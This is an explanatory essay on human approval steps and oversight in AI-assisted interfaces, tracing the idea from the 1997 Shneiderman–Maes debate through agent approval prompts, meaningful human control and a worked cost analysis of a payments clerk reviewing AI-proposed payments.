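# Human approval and control in AI-assisted user interfaces

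## Where the idea that AI suggests and people approve comes from

In many AI tools, the AI proposes something and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. An approval step is a point at which an AI's proposal takes effect only if a person, the reviewer, accepts it. Designers now use approval steps for e-mails, calendar entries, code changes, deletions and payments. This arrangement grew out of an argument in the 1990s about how much software should do on its own.

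Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, has a typical approval screen. Before it runs a command on the user's computer, it shows a small box headed "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands). The box gives a description of the command, such as "Run the test suite", and the command itself, in this case npm test. Below these are the line "This command requires approval" and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can answer yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin the same way; yes, and let a second AI model do most of the reviewing from now on; or no. If the user refuses and types a reason, the assistant receives it and continues working. A refusal without a reason normally stops the work.

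In the standard view of AI-assisted interfaces, the AI does the work and the user makes the final decision. In *Safety and approvals*, a guide to its AI assistant Work, the French company Mistral promises that nothing important happens in a connected tool unless the user approves it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same advice appears in fields from healthcare to business software, but they doubt that it works as companies now apply it. Software can guarantee that nothing happens until someone clicks, but whether the click expresses a decision depends on what the reviewer knew and did in the seconds before it.

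### The debate of 1997

In January and March 1997, the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman (University of Maryland) and Pattie Maes (MIT Media Laboratory) publicly debated who should be in charge of an interface. Shneiderman wanted the user to do things directly, and Maes wanted software agents, programs that act for the user while the user is busy with something else. In the published excerpts, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), they end up agreeing more than the title suggests.

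Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which the user points at visible objects, every action is quick and reversible, and the result shows within a tenth of a second. One demonstration was a film browser that displayed 1,500 films as dots, which the user could filter with sliders for length, year and popularity. Another plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and days spent waiting for a decision on their treatment. When odd lines of dots appeared, the team suspected a bug, clicked on the dots, and found a group of drug arrests from a single day in one county. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate all the patterns a person sees at a glance.

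Shneiderman also argued for direct control on the grounds of responsibility, calling it the central issue of the debate. People who can see what a system is doing and predict what it will do next are willing to take responsibility for the result. Shneiderman thought talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" worked against this because it encouraged the public to hold the computer responsible when the cause of a failure was always a programmer or an operator.

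Maes argued that overloaded computer users eventually have to delegate. Computers now gave access to a huge and changing network, most new users had no training, and the number of things to keep track of kept growing. Maes compared delegating to taking a car to a mechanic: the owner gives up control over the details, does not learn much about engines, and is content if the car runs. One of the Media Laboratory's experiments, Kasbah, was a marketplace in which agents bought and sold second-hand goods. A student could tell an agent to ask $12 for a music CD, to go no lower than $9, and to wait most of two months before dropping the price. The agent then negotiated with other people's agents. The limits the student set at the start would now count as a standing rule, a decision made in advance to allow, forbid or ask about a whole class of actions.

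An audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, where users' mistakes matter. Maes answered that the laboratory had deliberately chosen applications where an error, such as suggesting the wrong web page, does little harm, because it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. Shneiderman replied that operators who cannot predict an automatic system tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it could have helped. In a 1995 interview that Rogers quotes in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, Maes had already anticipated disputes over who is responsible when an agent buys something its user does not want.

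By the end of the debate, Shneiderman and Maes had each conceded something. Shneiderman accepted clever, adaptive algorithms "below the table", like a car engine that adjusts itself while the pedals keep working as the driver expects. Maes insisted that agents complement a good interface rather than replace it, that users must be able to bypass them, and that people should take responsibility for the agents that run on their behalf. Neither asked for a confirmation before every action. But if software may work out of sight, and a person must be able to control it and answer for it, an "approve" button is an obvious way to meet both conditions.

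### From LookOut to the Microsoft guidelines

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research took up the debate in his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* and argued against choosing a side. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software may take the next step. Horvitz gave twelve principles for building one. Automation should be a real improvement on doing the job by hand. Designers should assume that the software is often unsure what the user wants, and should consider how much an interruption would disrupt the user. The user should be able to call up the service, dismiss it, and refine what it produces. When the software is unsure, it should do less and get that part right rather than leave the user with something to undo.

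Horvitz illustrated the principles with LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's e-mail and calendar program. LookOut estimated from the text of a message how likely it was that the reader wanted to schedule something. It then chose whether to do nothing, ask the user, or go ahead by comparing the expected benefits and drawbacks of each. Even when it went ahead, LookOut only opened the calendar, filled in the date, time and subject of an appointment, and left the entry for the user to edit and save. If it could not work out a day, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user.

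That last click on "save" is recognisably an approval step, and the circumstances suited it. The user had just read the e-mail, so they knew what the appointment should say. If the system guessed wrong, the user usually only had to correct the entry or close the window.

Twenty years later, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), by a Microsoft team that included Horvitz, reduced 168 candidate recommendations from companies, articles and research papers to 18 guidelines. While developing them, the team asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples of each guideline in 20 existing products. Eight of the 18 correspond to principles in Horvitz's earlier paper. The first guidelines are to make clear what the system can do and how often it may be wrong. Five more cover what should happen when the system is wrong: users should be able to summon, dismiss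 and correct the AI easily, the AI should limit what it does when in doubt, and users should be able to find out why it acted as it did. Others concern changes over time, including one to show users how their actions will affect the system's later behaviour.

None of the 18 guidelines requires designers to ask for approval. An early draft included "informing the user when to take control" and "fallback to a human where ...", but the team found few applications of either in the products it inspected and merged both into the guideline about narrowing the service when in doubt. The study covered products such as music recommenders, autocomplete and photo organisers, where people can ignore suggestions they dislike, for example by skipping a song. Guidelines for such suggestions do not establish what a reviewer needs before releasing money.

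### The same idea in today's agents

An AI agent today is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a multi-step task, using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a company database. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of how ordinary users fare with commercial agents, traces these products back to the Shneiderman–Maes debate and to mixed-initiative interfaces. The approval prompt shows this influence most clearly.

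Mistral's Work stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, and the user chooses "Continue", "Always allow" or "Decline". ChatGPT may show a card that describes the proposed action, with options such as "Deny", "Allow once" and, for some personal accounts, "Always allow". OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists purchases, deletions, changes to security settings and the sharing of health or financial information among the actions that may need extra review. OpenAI does not offer "Always allow" for actions that require this review.

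These prompts look like LookOut's, but errors can do far more harm. A calendar entry stays on the user's own screen, whereas an e-mail to a customer cannot be taken back once it is sent. Mistral tells users to check the recipients, subject, content and destination before they click "Continue". It also warns that the stop button may come too late, because an action that has already reached the other system should be considered done. The advice is sensible, but it leaves all the checking to the user. Rogers found Maes as optimistic as ever about agents, but in the same interview Maes complained that their makers optimise the engineering and neglect what MIT News quotes her as calling "human-design issues".

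Human approval is now one option among several, even in the products that made it familiar. Two of the four answers in the Claude Code box reduce the number of later prompts. In recent versions, the box belongs to a setting called Manual mode. Sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code normally start in auto mode instead, where a separate AI model does most of the reviewing, allowing or blocking proposed actions in place of a person.

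### Gates and switches

People use "human in the loop" for nearly all of these arrangements, including some that have little in common. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose sorting them by cause and effect. With a human in the loop, no output appears or takes effect without a person's contribution, such as a required approval. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by default, but a person can veto or correct what it does. Baum and Laux object to the usual scale of automation levels because it treats a veto as just slightly more automated than an approval, when the person's role has changed in kind.

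A designer can tell a gate from a switch by checking what happens when the reviewer is away. Work waits for approval if there is a gate, but goes out unchecked if there is only a switch.

A person's control can differ from one part of a system to the next. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. The driver can influence the braking at most indirectly, by adjusting its settings beforehand, which Baum and Laux count as a further, anticipatory way of being on the loop. Similarly, a Claude Code user who answers "yes" to one command is in the loop for that command, while one who answers "don't ask again" sets a standing rule that lets later commands of the same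 kind run without approval.

A person at a gate is in the loop if the process needs their sign-off, even if they give it without thinking. Baum and Laux set a higher bar for an overseer, who must be systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously and to intervene, be in a position to do so, and aim to substantially reduce the risks. Someone who must click "approve" for every case, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but is not an overseer by this definition. Such an approval is a rubber stamp, meaning that it is given as routine, without a check that could have led to rejection.

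Baum and Laux also claim that oversight is inherently an on-the-loop role, so a reviewer at a gate who actually checks the proposals is doing two jobs at once. This seems too strong, since someone who reads each proposal and rejects the bad ones is overseeing the system in any ordinary sense of the word. They separate the jobs because a person who helps run a process may lack the distance to criticise it, and they suggest that somebody else should watch the overall pattern of decisions. A designer can follow that advice without adopting their terminology. The weaker claim, that passing proposals through a gate is not in itself oversight, is enough to show that the existence of an approval step is little evidence of oversight.

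Automation bias and approval fatigue are the most common ways an approval step becomes a formality. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many requests for approval. Mitchell and colleagues connect it with agents that keep stopping to ask their users for permission.

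### A clerk and 400 payments

In a hypothetical company, an AI reads incoming invoices and proposes 400 supplier payments a day. Eight of them are wrong because the AI has, for example, entered an invoice twice, misread an amount or picked up someone else's bank details. Each wrong payment that goes out costs the company £500 on average. One clerk, who earns £20 an hour, has two hours a day to approve the payments, which works out at 18 seconds and 10 pence in wages per payment.

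No payment goes out until the clerk clicks to approve it, but checking one is much harder than checking an appointment was for the LookOut user, who had just read the e-mail and could see at once whether the appointment matched it. The clerk did not order the goods, and must open the invoice, and perhaps the purchase order and the supplier's record, to find out whether the payment is right.

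## Decide what human control is for

Whether 18 seconds per payment is enough depends on why the company wants the clerk there. If the clerk's job is to stop wrong payments, the company should count how many the clerk stops. That count is of little use if the clerk is there so that an auditor or an angry supplier has somebody to question.

An approval step can serve at least four separate purposes, and a step that serves one well may do nothing for the others. Discussions of AI often fail to distinguish these purposes. Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position* presents human involvement as a moral decision rather than a temporary safeguard. Two of the worries behind it are that language models invent references and that nobody may be accountable to a medical trainee harmed by an AI-assisted recommendation. Even if the model never invented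 a reference, the trainee would still have nobody to complain to.

### Four reasons for giving a person the last word

The most common argument for human control is that a person who reviews an AI's proposals will catch some of its mistakes before they take effect. This works only if the person can recognise mistakes that the AI misses without blocking too many good proposals. Baum and Laux point out that a reviewer's value as an independent check often depends on whether they form a judgement alongside the AI or through it. They contrast a radiologist, who weighs an AI's flags against the mammogram and the patient's history, with a surgeon who sees the inside of the body through a digital overlay. A clerk who opens the invoice is in the radiologist's position, while one who reads only the AI's summary of it is closer to the surgeon's.

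The World Economic Forum argues in *The oversight paradox* (2026) that reviewers stay competent by practising the work that the AI has taken over, so their skills may decline as the AI improves. The report doesn't measure this decline, but it is easy to believe of a clerk who has not matched an invoice to a purchase order by hand for a year. An approval step meant to catch errors has to prevent more harm than it causes, and by enough to justify the reviewer's time.

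Accountability is a separate reason for human control. When a decision harms someone, there should be a person who can explain it, take the blame if blame is due, and put things right. This argument depends on software being unable to do this in the sense that matters. It also depends on the person having had some real control, since it is unfair to blame people for what they could not have known or changed. The approval step must therefore connect the decision to someone who understood it and could have refused, and a name in a log is not enough to establish either.

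A third reason for human control is the user's authority over their own affairs. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight or reply to a friend is entitled to decide where they fly and what they tell the friend, even if they decide badly. The approval step has to present the choice early enough for the user to decide and in terms they understand, and the agent has to abide by a refusal. The user doesn't have to be good at spotting errors. This reason applies only when the matter is the user's own, so it doesn't apply to the payments clerk, who handles the company's money.

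Finally, a person affected by a decision may have a claim to have their case considered by another person, who can listen to their reasons and notice what is unusual about it. One argument for this is that affected people have information the system lacks. Another is that a hearing matters even when it doesn't change the decision. Both arguments require the reviewer to consider the case, and a signature is poor evidence that the reviewer did so.

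*Reason giving without reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) describes a plan in Nevada for an AI tool to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents, with the aim of cutting the ruling process from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each draft and sign it if they agreed. If they disagreed, they would revise it, and the state's employment department would investigate the discrepancy. Every claimant would formally get a human decision. But it is hard to see how a referee could weigh a hearing transcript and the evidence in five minutes, and only disagreement would create extra work.

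Companies and governments also want people to trust the AI systems they use, a motive for human control that serves none of these ends. In a podcast from the University of Oxford (2026), Laux remarked that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. An approval step can gain that trust even if the reviewer reads nothing.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many states and campaigners agreed that people must keep such control over the use of force, but not on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to say what it requires in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person present is not enough, since that person's task may be "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a phrase quoted from earlier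 work on weapons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can stop someone from acting on a reason they fully accept, so the process does not respond to reasons. Brainwashing produces actions that respond to someone else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both ideas to whole arrangements of people, software and institutions to derive two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

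Tracking requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. To make this precise, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would have happened if the facts had been different. For a payment, let P stand for "the company owes this sum to this supplier and has not yet paid it". The arrangement tracks P if two things hold over a reasonable range of circumstances:

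- if P were false, the payment would not go out;
- if P were true, the payment would go out.

A system can give correct answers for a long time while relying on the wrong evidence. "Why Should I Trust You?" describes an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. A payments AI that recognises duplicate bills by their invoice number has a similar flaw, because it will miss a bill that a supplier sends again under a new number.

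The test applies to the AI and the clerk together. If the clerk approves everything, the arrangement tracks exactly what the AI tracks, and the clerk adds no control. The clerk improves the tracking by refusing payments that the AI got wrong, such as one for a delivery that the clerk knows never arrived, and worsens it by refusing correct ones.

The reasons may belong to designers, managers or lawmakers rather than the reviewer, and they may be bad reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can have it under meaningful human control. By the same logic, a finance director who uses the payments AI to send money to a shell company can have the AI under meaningful human control. That control makes the director culpable for the payments, which are still illegitimate.

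Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Splitting these requirements between two people is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but expect the commanders to allow for them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The result is a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

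Such a gap could arise at the invented company without anyone behaving badly. The software vendor's engineers know that the AI does not compare the bank details on an invoice with the supplier's record, but they assume that the clerk does. The clerk knows that the approval is in their own name but thinks the AI has already checked the details.

Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier choice. Drunk drivers may be unable to control the car, but they can be responsible for a crash because they chose to drink. Similarly, if a manager gives a clerk two hours to approve 400 payments, knowing that each takes several minutes to check properly, responsibility for a missed error may trace back to the manager's decision rather than the clerk's click.

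Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not say how reliable the tracking must be, and they grant that people may disagree about which reasons are relevant. For designers, the most useful consequence of their account is that approving each action is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. Some writers on weapons hold that a person must decide on every attack shortly before it happens. Others think a commander can keep control by following a proper procedure when choosing where and how to deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the second view in principle, but they doubt that commanders currently understand the weapons well enough.

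### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and leaves other aims, such as autonomy and accountability, for separate discussion. It defines a person as an effective overseer if and only if they have sufficient knowledge of the situation (epistemic access), the ability to change the outcome (causal power), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A clerk can have any three of these and lack the fourth. Each comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the context.

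Suppose the clerk is alert, conscientious and able to block any payment, but the screen shows only the supplier's name and the amount. If a fraudster changed the supplier's bank details yesterday, the clerk cannot tell, and so lacks epistemic access. The clerk doesn't need to study machine learning to fix this. According to Sterz and colleagues, overseers can lack a good deal of knowledge as long as they know enough to recognise a risk and know what to do about it. Too little time can also prevent epistemic access, because a purchase order that takes a minute to find is of little use to someone with 18 seconds.

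If the clerk has all the documents and plenty of time, but the accounting software releases every payment at five o'clock whatever the clerk has clicked, the clerk has knowledge but no causal power. Sterz and colleagues call buttons that have no effect "pseudo-options".

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz et al., 2026) describes a milder form of this problem. For three months, the researchers followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the tutors' feedback before relying on it, and used it to update the assistant only once. A redesigned interface made the work more stimulating, but the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for this, because the fault lies in the oversight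 itself. The study covered only eight tutors on one course, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and then carry it out. A well-informed clerk with a working "reject" button may still notice, around payment 350, that they haven't read the last dozen. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind is bound to wander. Such lapses are due more to the job than to the character of the person doing it.

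The remaining condition is the clerk's intentions. A clerk with a bonus for clearing the queue by noon may recognise a duplicate invoice and approve it anyway. Sterz and colleagues note that overseers who must file a report whenever they overrule the system may avoid overruling it, even when they should. Nevada's referees would have a similar incentive if each disagreement set off an investigation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers cannot screen out bad intentions, but they can make good ones more likely by making the work more satisfying.

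Sterz and colleagues hold that knowledge, causal power and self-control are also jointly sufficient for moral responsibility. On their account, effectiveness therefore amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The clerk who lets the duplicate through for the bonus is responsible but ineffective, while the clerk who never saw the changed bank details is neither responsible nor effective. It follows that a company that wants the clerk only to answer for the payments has to provide the same information, working controls and bearable workload as one that wants the clerk to catch errors.

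### What the official principles leave open

Three influential sets of principles give human control a prominent place but emphasise different reasons for it. The expert group that advised the European Commission in 2019 started from autonomy, writing that AI systems "should support human autonomy and decision-making" (quoted in PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight*). EU lawmakers later based the AI Act's oversight requirement on the same principle, according to In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*.

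The European Commission's web page for its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* lists human agency and oversight as one of seven requirements, and organisations can provide the oversight with a human in the loop, on the loop or "in command". The law firm Pinsent Masons explains "in command" as the ability to oversee the system's overall activity and decide whether, when and how to use it. A clerk who approves every payment and a director who could switch the AI off therefore both count as oversight, although their roles have little in common. Pinsent Masons adds that a system needs more testing and governance when people can exercise less oversight, which implies that these measures can partly replace oversight.

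UNESCO's (2021) recommendation on the ethics of AI, which is voluntary for member states, puts more weight on responsibility. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, states should ensure that ethical and legal liability for AI systems can always be attributed to humans, and life-and-death decisions should not, as a rule, be handed to AI. UNESCO accepts that its principles can conflict in practice and calls for assessing such conflicts in context, guided by proportionality and human rights.

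The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised 2024) calls for safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", appropriate to the context and the state of the art. It also calls for giving people harmed by an output the information they need to challenge it. Digital Policy Alert records that the text said "human determination" rather than "human agency and oversight" until the revision. The new phrase seems weaker, since a person can oversee a decision without determining it.

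None of these bodies sets a minimum standard for human reviewers or says how large a drop in accuracy would be acceptable in order to keep them. This is understandable, because their documents have to cover everything from chatbots to hospitals. But it means that their requirement for human oversight is not by itself a reason to make a clerk approve each payment.

### When the AI alone makes fewer serious errors

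Suppose the vendor improves the payments AI so that one payment in 400 is wrong, down from eight in 400. The clerk works as before. Assume that the catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects, is 50%. Assume also that the clerk rejects 1% of correct payments, and that each false rejection costs £100 in late fees and telephone calls. A wrong payment still costs £500.

| Per day | Original AI | Improved AI |
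|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments proposed | 8 | 1 |
| Loss the clerk prevents | 8 × 50% × £500 = £2,000 | 1 × 50% × £500 = £250 |
| Cost of false rejections | 392 × 1% × £100 = £392 | 399 × 1% × £100 = £399 |
| Clerk's wages | £40 | £40 |
| Net effect of the approval step | £1,568 gained | £189 lost |

With these numbers, the clerk stops being worth the money once the AI makes fewer than about two errors a day. If a false rejection counts as an error, the improved AI makes one error a day on its own and between four and five with the clerk reviewing its work.

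A reviewer who can only accept or reject never creates a wrong payment, so the extra errors in the table must come from rejecting correct ones. In accounts departments these errors are usually mild, because a payment refused today can go out tomorrow. Elsewhere a refusal can be the more serious error, as when a reviewer blocks an urgent treatment or a benefit that someone needs for rent. Reviewers who may rewrite proposals can introduce new errors of any kind. Before accepting that a human veto makes things worse, a designer should find out which kind of error reviewers are adding.

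Where the veto does make things worse, the case for dropping it is simple. It was supposed to protect people, but it costs money and more people suffer serious errors because of it. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) makes this case for decisions by the state, such as bail and welfare, and finds no general justification for a right to a human decision after a machine has classified someone. Adding a human backstop may raise the total number of errors, and resources spent on reviewing single cases are not available for repairing the system.

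Huq's evidence is suggestive but dated. In studies of risk scores for offenders, probation officers who overrode the score made the predictions less accurate. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines non-binding in 2005, sentencing differences between judges nearly doubled in some places. The sentencing example is weaker because, as Huq concedes in a footnote, a difference between judges doesn't necessarily mean that any of them made a mistake. Both examples also involve simple scoring tools or rules. They show that human discretion can make a system worse, but how often it does so with current AI still has to be measured.

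A more modest proposal is to offer human review only to people who receive an unfavorable machine decision. The standard example is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who failed an automated background check for housing assistance because of an error that only "one conscientious human being" took the trouble to discover. Huq answers with an imaginary Elizabeth Taylor, who was correctly refused but also appeals. The reviewer cannot easily tell the two apart. Money and education may influence the decision to appeal more than the merits of the case do, and each mistaken reversal can deprive someone else of a benefit. Huq prefers audits and a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision".

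This argument is hard to fault on the total number of errors, if the audits happen. It is less convincing as an answer to Catherine Taylor, who complained that her own file was wrong. Huq allows that individual reviews may help diagnose faults in a system, and an agency that never hears from people like her has one fewer way to learn that its records are bad.

The other three reasons for human control do not depend on the reviewer being more accurate than the AI, so the arithmetic cannot refute them. It can still be a reason to ask whether they require a veto in every case.

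Accountability always requires a responsible person, but it only sometimes requires an approval step, and it does not for payments. Even the improved AI sends out one wrong payment a day, and somebody should answer for it. The finance manager can do that if they know the error rate, chose to let the AI pay without individual approvals, and accept responsibility for the consequences. This would satisfy the tracing condition better than a clerk who has 18 seconds and half the documents. The argument for a separate human decision is stronger when an act is grave and irreversible, since "we accepted a certain error rate" is a poor explanation to give the family of someone who has died.

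Users' authority over their own affairs is also a reason for human control, even when the AI performs better. A user may want to choose a flight even if the assistant is better at finding cheap ones. What counts as an error in a person's own affairs also depends partly on what that person wants, which limits how far the AI can outperform them. But people can delegate their authority. Someone who tells an agent to reorder printer paper without asking has made a decision and is still in control, provided that they understood what they were allowing and can withdraw the permission. This reason for control does not extend to decisions whose consequences fall on others, such as a doctor's decision to overrule a more accurate system.

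The most disputed purpose of human control is to satisfy people's claim to have a person consider their case. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, lists China, the European Union, the United States and the African Union among those that have endorsed a right of this kind. It describes three forms: contesting an AI's decision before a human reviewer, opting out of AI decisions, and excluding machines from certain decisions. None requires a person to approve everything an AI proposes. Under a right to contest, for instance, a reviewer looks carefully at the cases people bring, which is arguably more useful to them than a glance at every case.

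Huq doubts that there is much of a moral claim here. A welfare applicant may find it less humiliating to deal with software than with a powerful stranger who might dislike them. If the law fixes a closed list of relevant facts, a human listener may have nothing to add. The wish for a human may also fade with habit, a possibility that The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* also raises. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object that arguments from human failings overlook the complexity of decisions about people, which involve special emotional and moral considerations.

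Huq agrees that machines should not make decisions with an ethical component, but only because of the limits of 2020 technology. That reason weakens as the technology improves, and a tool that drafts a whole benefit ruling from a hearing transcript already goes well beyond the predictive scores Huq had in mind. Anyone who thinks a person should judge another person's excuses or hardship, however capable the machine, needs a moral reason of the kind Solove and Matsumi suggest. Such a reason seems strongest where the decision involves blame, mercy or discretion. Where a hearing matters only because it corrects the facts, the case for a human judge again depends on performance, and a system with better records could serve the same purpose.

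In the invented company, the only reason for the clerk to check all 400 payments is to catch errors, and that reason holds only while the AI makes enough errors for the clerk to find. The improved AI would still need a manager who understands it and is accountable for it, and owners who can withdraw it. A sole trader whose invoices it keeps refusing as suspicious would still have good reason to ask for a person to review the case.

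## Choose how the person and the AI share the work

The AI could wait for the clerk to approve every payment, stay silent until the clerk asks it something, or pay the invoices itself and send the clerk a list in the evening. A designer has to choose an arrangement for each kind of action, based mainly on how much harm a mistake would do and how likely a person is to notice it in time.

### Six arrangements and a ten-level scale

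The best-known scale of automation has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In Shneiderman's summary in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer offers no help at level 1, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The table orders six common arrangements by how much the AI does without being asked and gives the nearest level for each.

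| Arrangement | What the payments AI does | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Answers when consulted | Tells the clerk, on request, whether an invoice resembles an earlier one | No exact match |
| Offers alternatives | Lists the supplier records that might belong to an invoice | 2 (all options) or 3 (a few) |
| Drafts for editing | Fills in a payment form, which the clerk corrects and sends | 4 |
| Acts after approval | Pays once the clerk clicks "approve" | 5 |
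| Acts unless vetoed | Pays at five o'clock unless the clerk objects | 6 |
| Acts and reports | Pays at once and sends the clerk a list | 7 |

Levels 8 and 9 differ from level 7 only in when the computer tells the human what it did. At level 8 it does so if the human asks, and at level 9 only if it decides to. The scale has no separate level for an AI that waits for questions, because the lower half ranks systems by how much the computer offers, regardless of who starts the exchange.

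The steps between levels are not equally large. A draft with every field filled in and a "send" button underneath is very close to an approval step, and LookOut's appointments were on that border. The step from level 5 to level 6 is larger than it looks on the scale, because the system no longer waits for approval and instead acts unless the person stops it.

A single number is also a poor description of a system that does several things. In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens therefore divided automation into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The payments AI reads the invoices, compares them with the company's records, proposes payments and sends the money. The approval step comes only after the third stage, when the software has already done all the reading and comparing.

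If the AI misreads £1,300 as £7,300 in the first stage, the approval screen shows £7,300 as the invoice amount, and the clerk can only discover the mistake by going back to the invoice. A designer who wants a person to catch reading errors therefore has to give that person the original document, even if the later stages have little automation.

The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) recommended different levels of automation for different stages for safety reasons. Its expert panel, which the Federal Aviation Administration had asked for advice, favoured reliable, high-level automation for gathering and presenting information. For choosing an action, it recommended high automation only where uncertainty and risk were low. Elsewhere, the computer should at most suggest a preferred option (level 4). The panel warned that even a suggestion could erode controllers'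 vigilance and skills. It recommended designing systems to guard against this and ensuring that recovery from a failure did not depend on skills that were likely to fade.

### High automation with high control

Shneiderman argues that a good design can combine high computer automation with high human control, so he charts the two on separate axes. He rejects the view, suggested by the ten levels, that people must give up some control whenever they automate something.

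One example is a phone camera, which lets the user control the picture without approving any of the camera's adjustments. The camera sets the aperture and focus and compensates for a shaking hand on its own. But the screen shows the picture before the user takes it, and if the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can tap on the person.

Shneiderman works through the four corners of the chart with devices that give patients pain relief:

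- A simple drip delivers a fixed dose of morphine, with little automation and little control.
- A more automated device chooses the dose from the time of day and body sensors, which cannot measure how much pain the patient feels.
- A hand-held trigger lets the patient decide when to have a dose, with a lockout of typically six to ten minutes to prevent an overdose.
- The preferred design keeps the trigger but uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose, explains to patients why there are limits, and lets a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of devices.

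None of these designs has a person approve a machine's proposals. The last one is closer to the reverse, since the patient makes the request and the software can reject it.

Too much automation can kill, and so can too much human control. The designers of an automatic flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX believed that it could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it. To guard against too much human control, aircraft have interlocks that stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor indicates that the plane is on the ground. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), which restates the framework, calls these failures over-automation and over-control. Some tasks still call for full automation or full human control. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and a pianist would gain nothing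 from automating the playing.

Shneiderman's objection holds when the scale is used to describe whole products. Sheridan was also surprised at how seriously people had taken the published levels, according to a remark from 2000 that Shneiderman quotes. But a second axis does not remove the trade-off for a single decision, since a payment, for example, either waits for the clerk or doesn't. Shneiderman also acknowledges that there are no objective measures of control and autonomy yet, so anyone who places a product in the favoured corner relies on judgement.

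The two-dimensional view is most useful to a designer as a reminder that approval is only one source of control. The invented company could let the clerk put a supplier on hold, see at a glance which bank details have changed this week, and recall a payment until the bank's cut-off time. These features would give the clerk more control without adding requests for approval.

### When asking is worth the cost

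The National Research Council's advice depends on uncertainty and risk but does not say how to weigh one against the other. A simple rule can do this for an individual action. It needs four quantities:

- p, the probability that the AI's proposal is right;
- L, the loss if a wrong proposal takes effect;
- r, the reviewer's catch rate;
- c, the cost of asking, such as the reviewer's time.

If the AI acts without asking, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If it asks, the company pays c every time and still suffers the loss from wrong proposals that the reviewer misses, so the expected loss is c + (1 − r) × (1 − p) × L. Asking is better when the second figure is lower than the first, which simplifies to:

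**r × (1 − p) × L > c**

The left side is the loss that a request can be expected to prevent.

The payments AI is right 392 times out of 400, so p is 0.98. A wrong payment costs £500, and the clerk's 18 seconds cost 10 pence. Assume this time that the clerk catches three-quarters of the errors, so r is 0.75. A request then prevents an expected loss of 0.75 × 0.02 × £500 = £7.50. This is 75 times the cost of the clerk's time, so the AI should ask.

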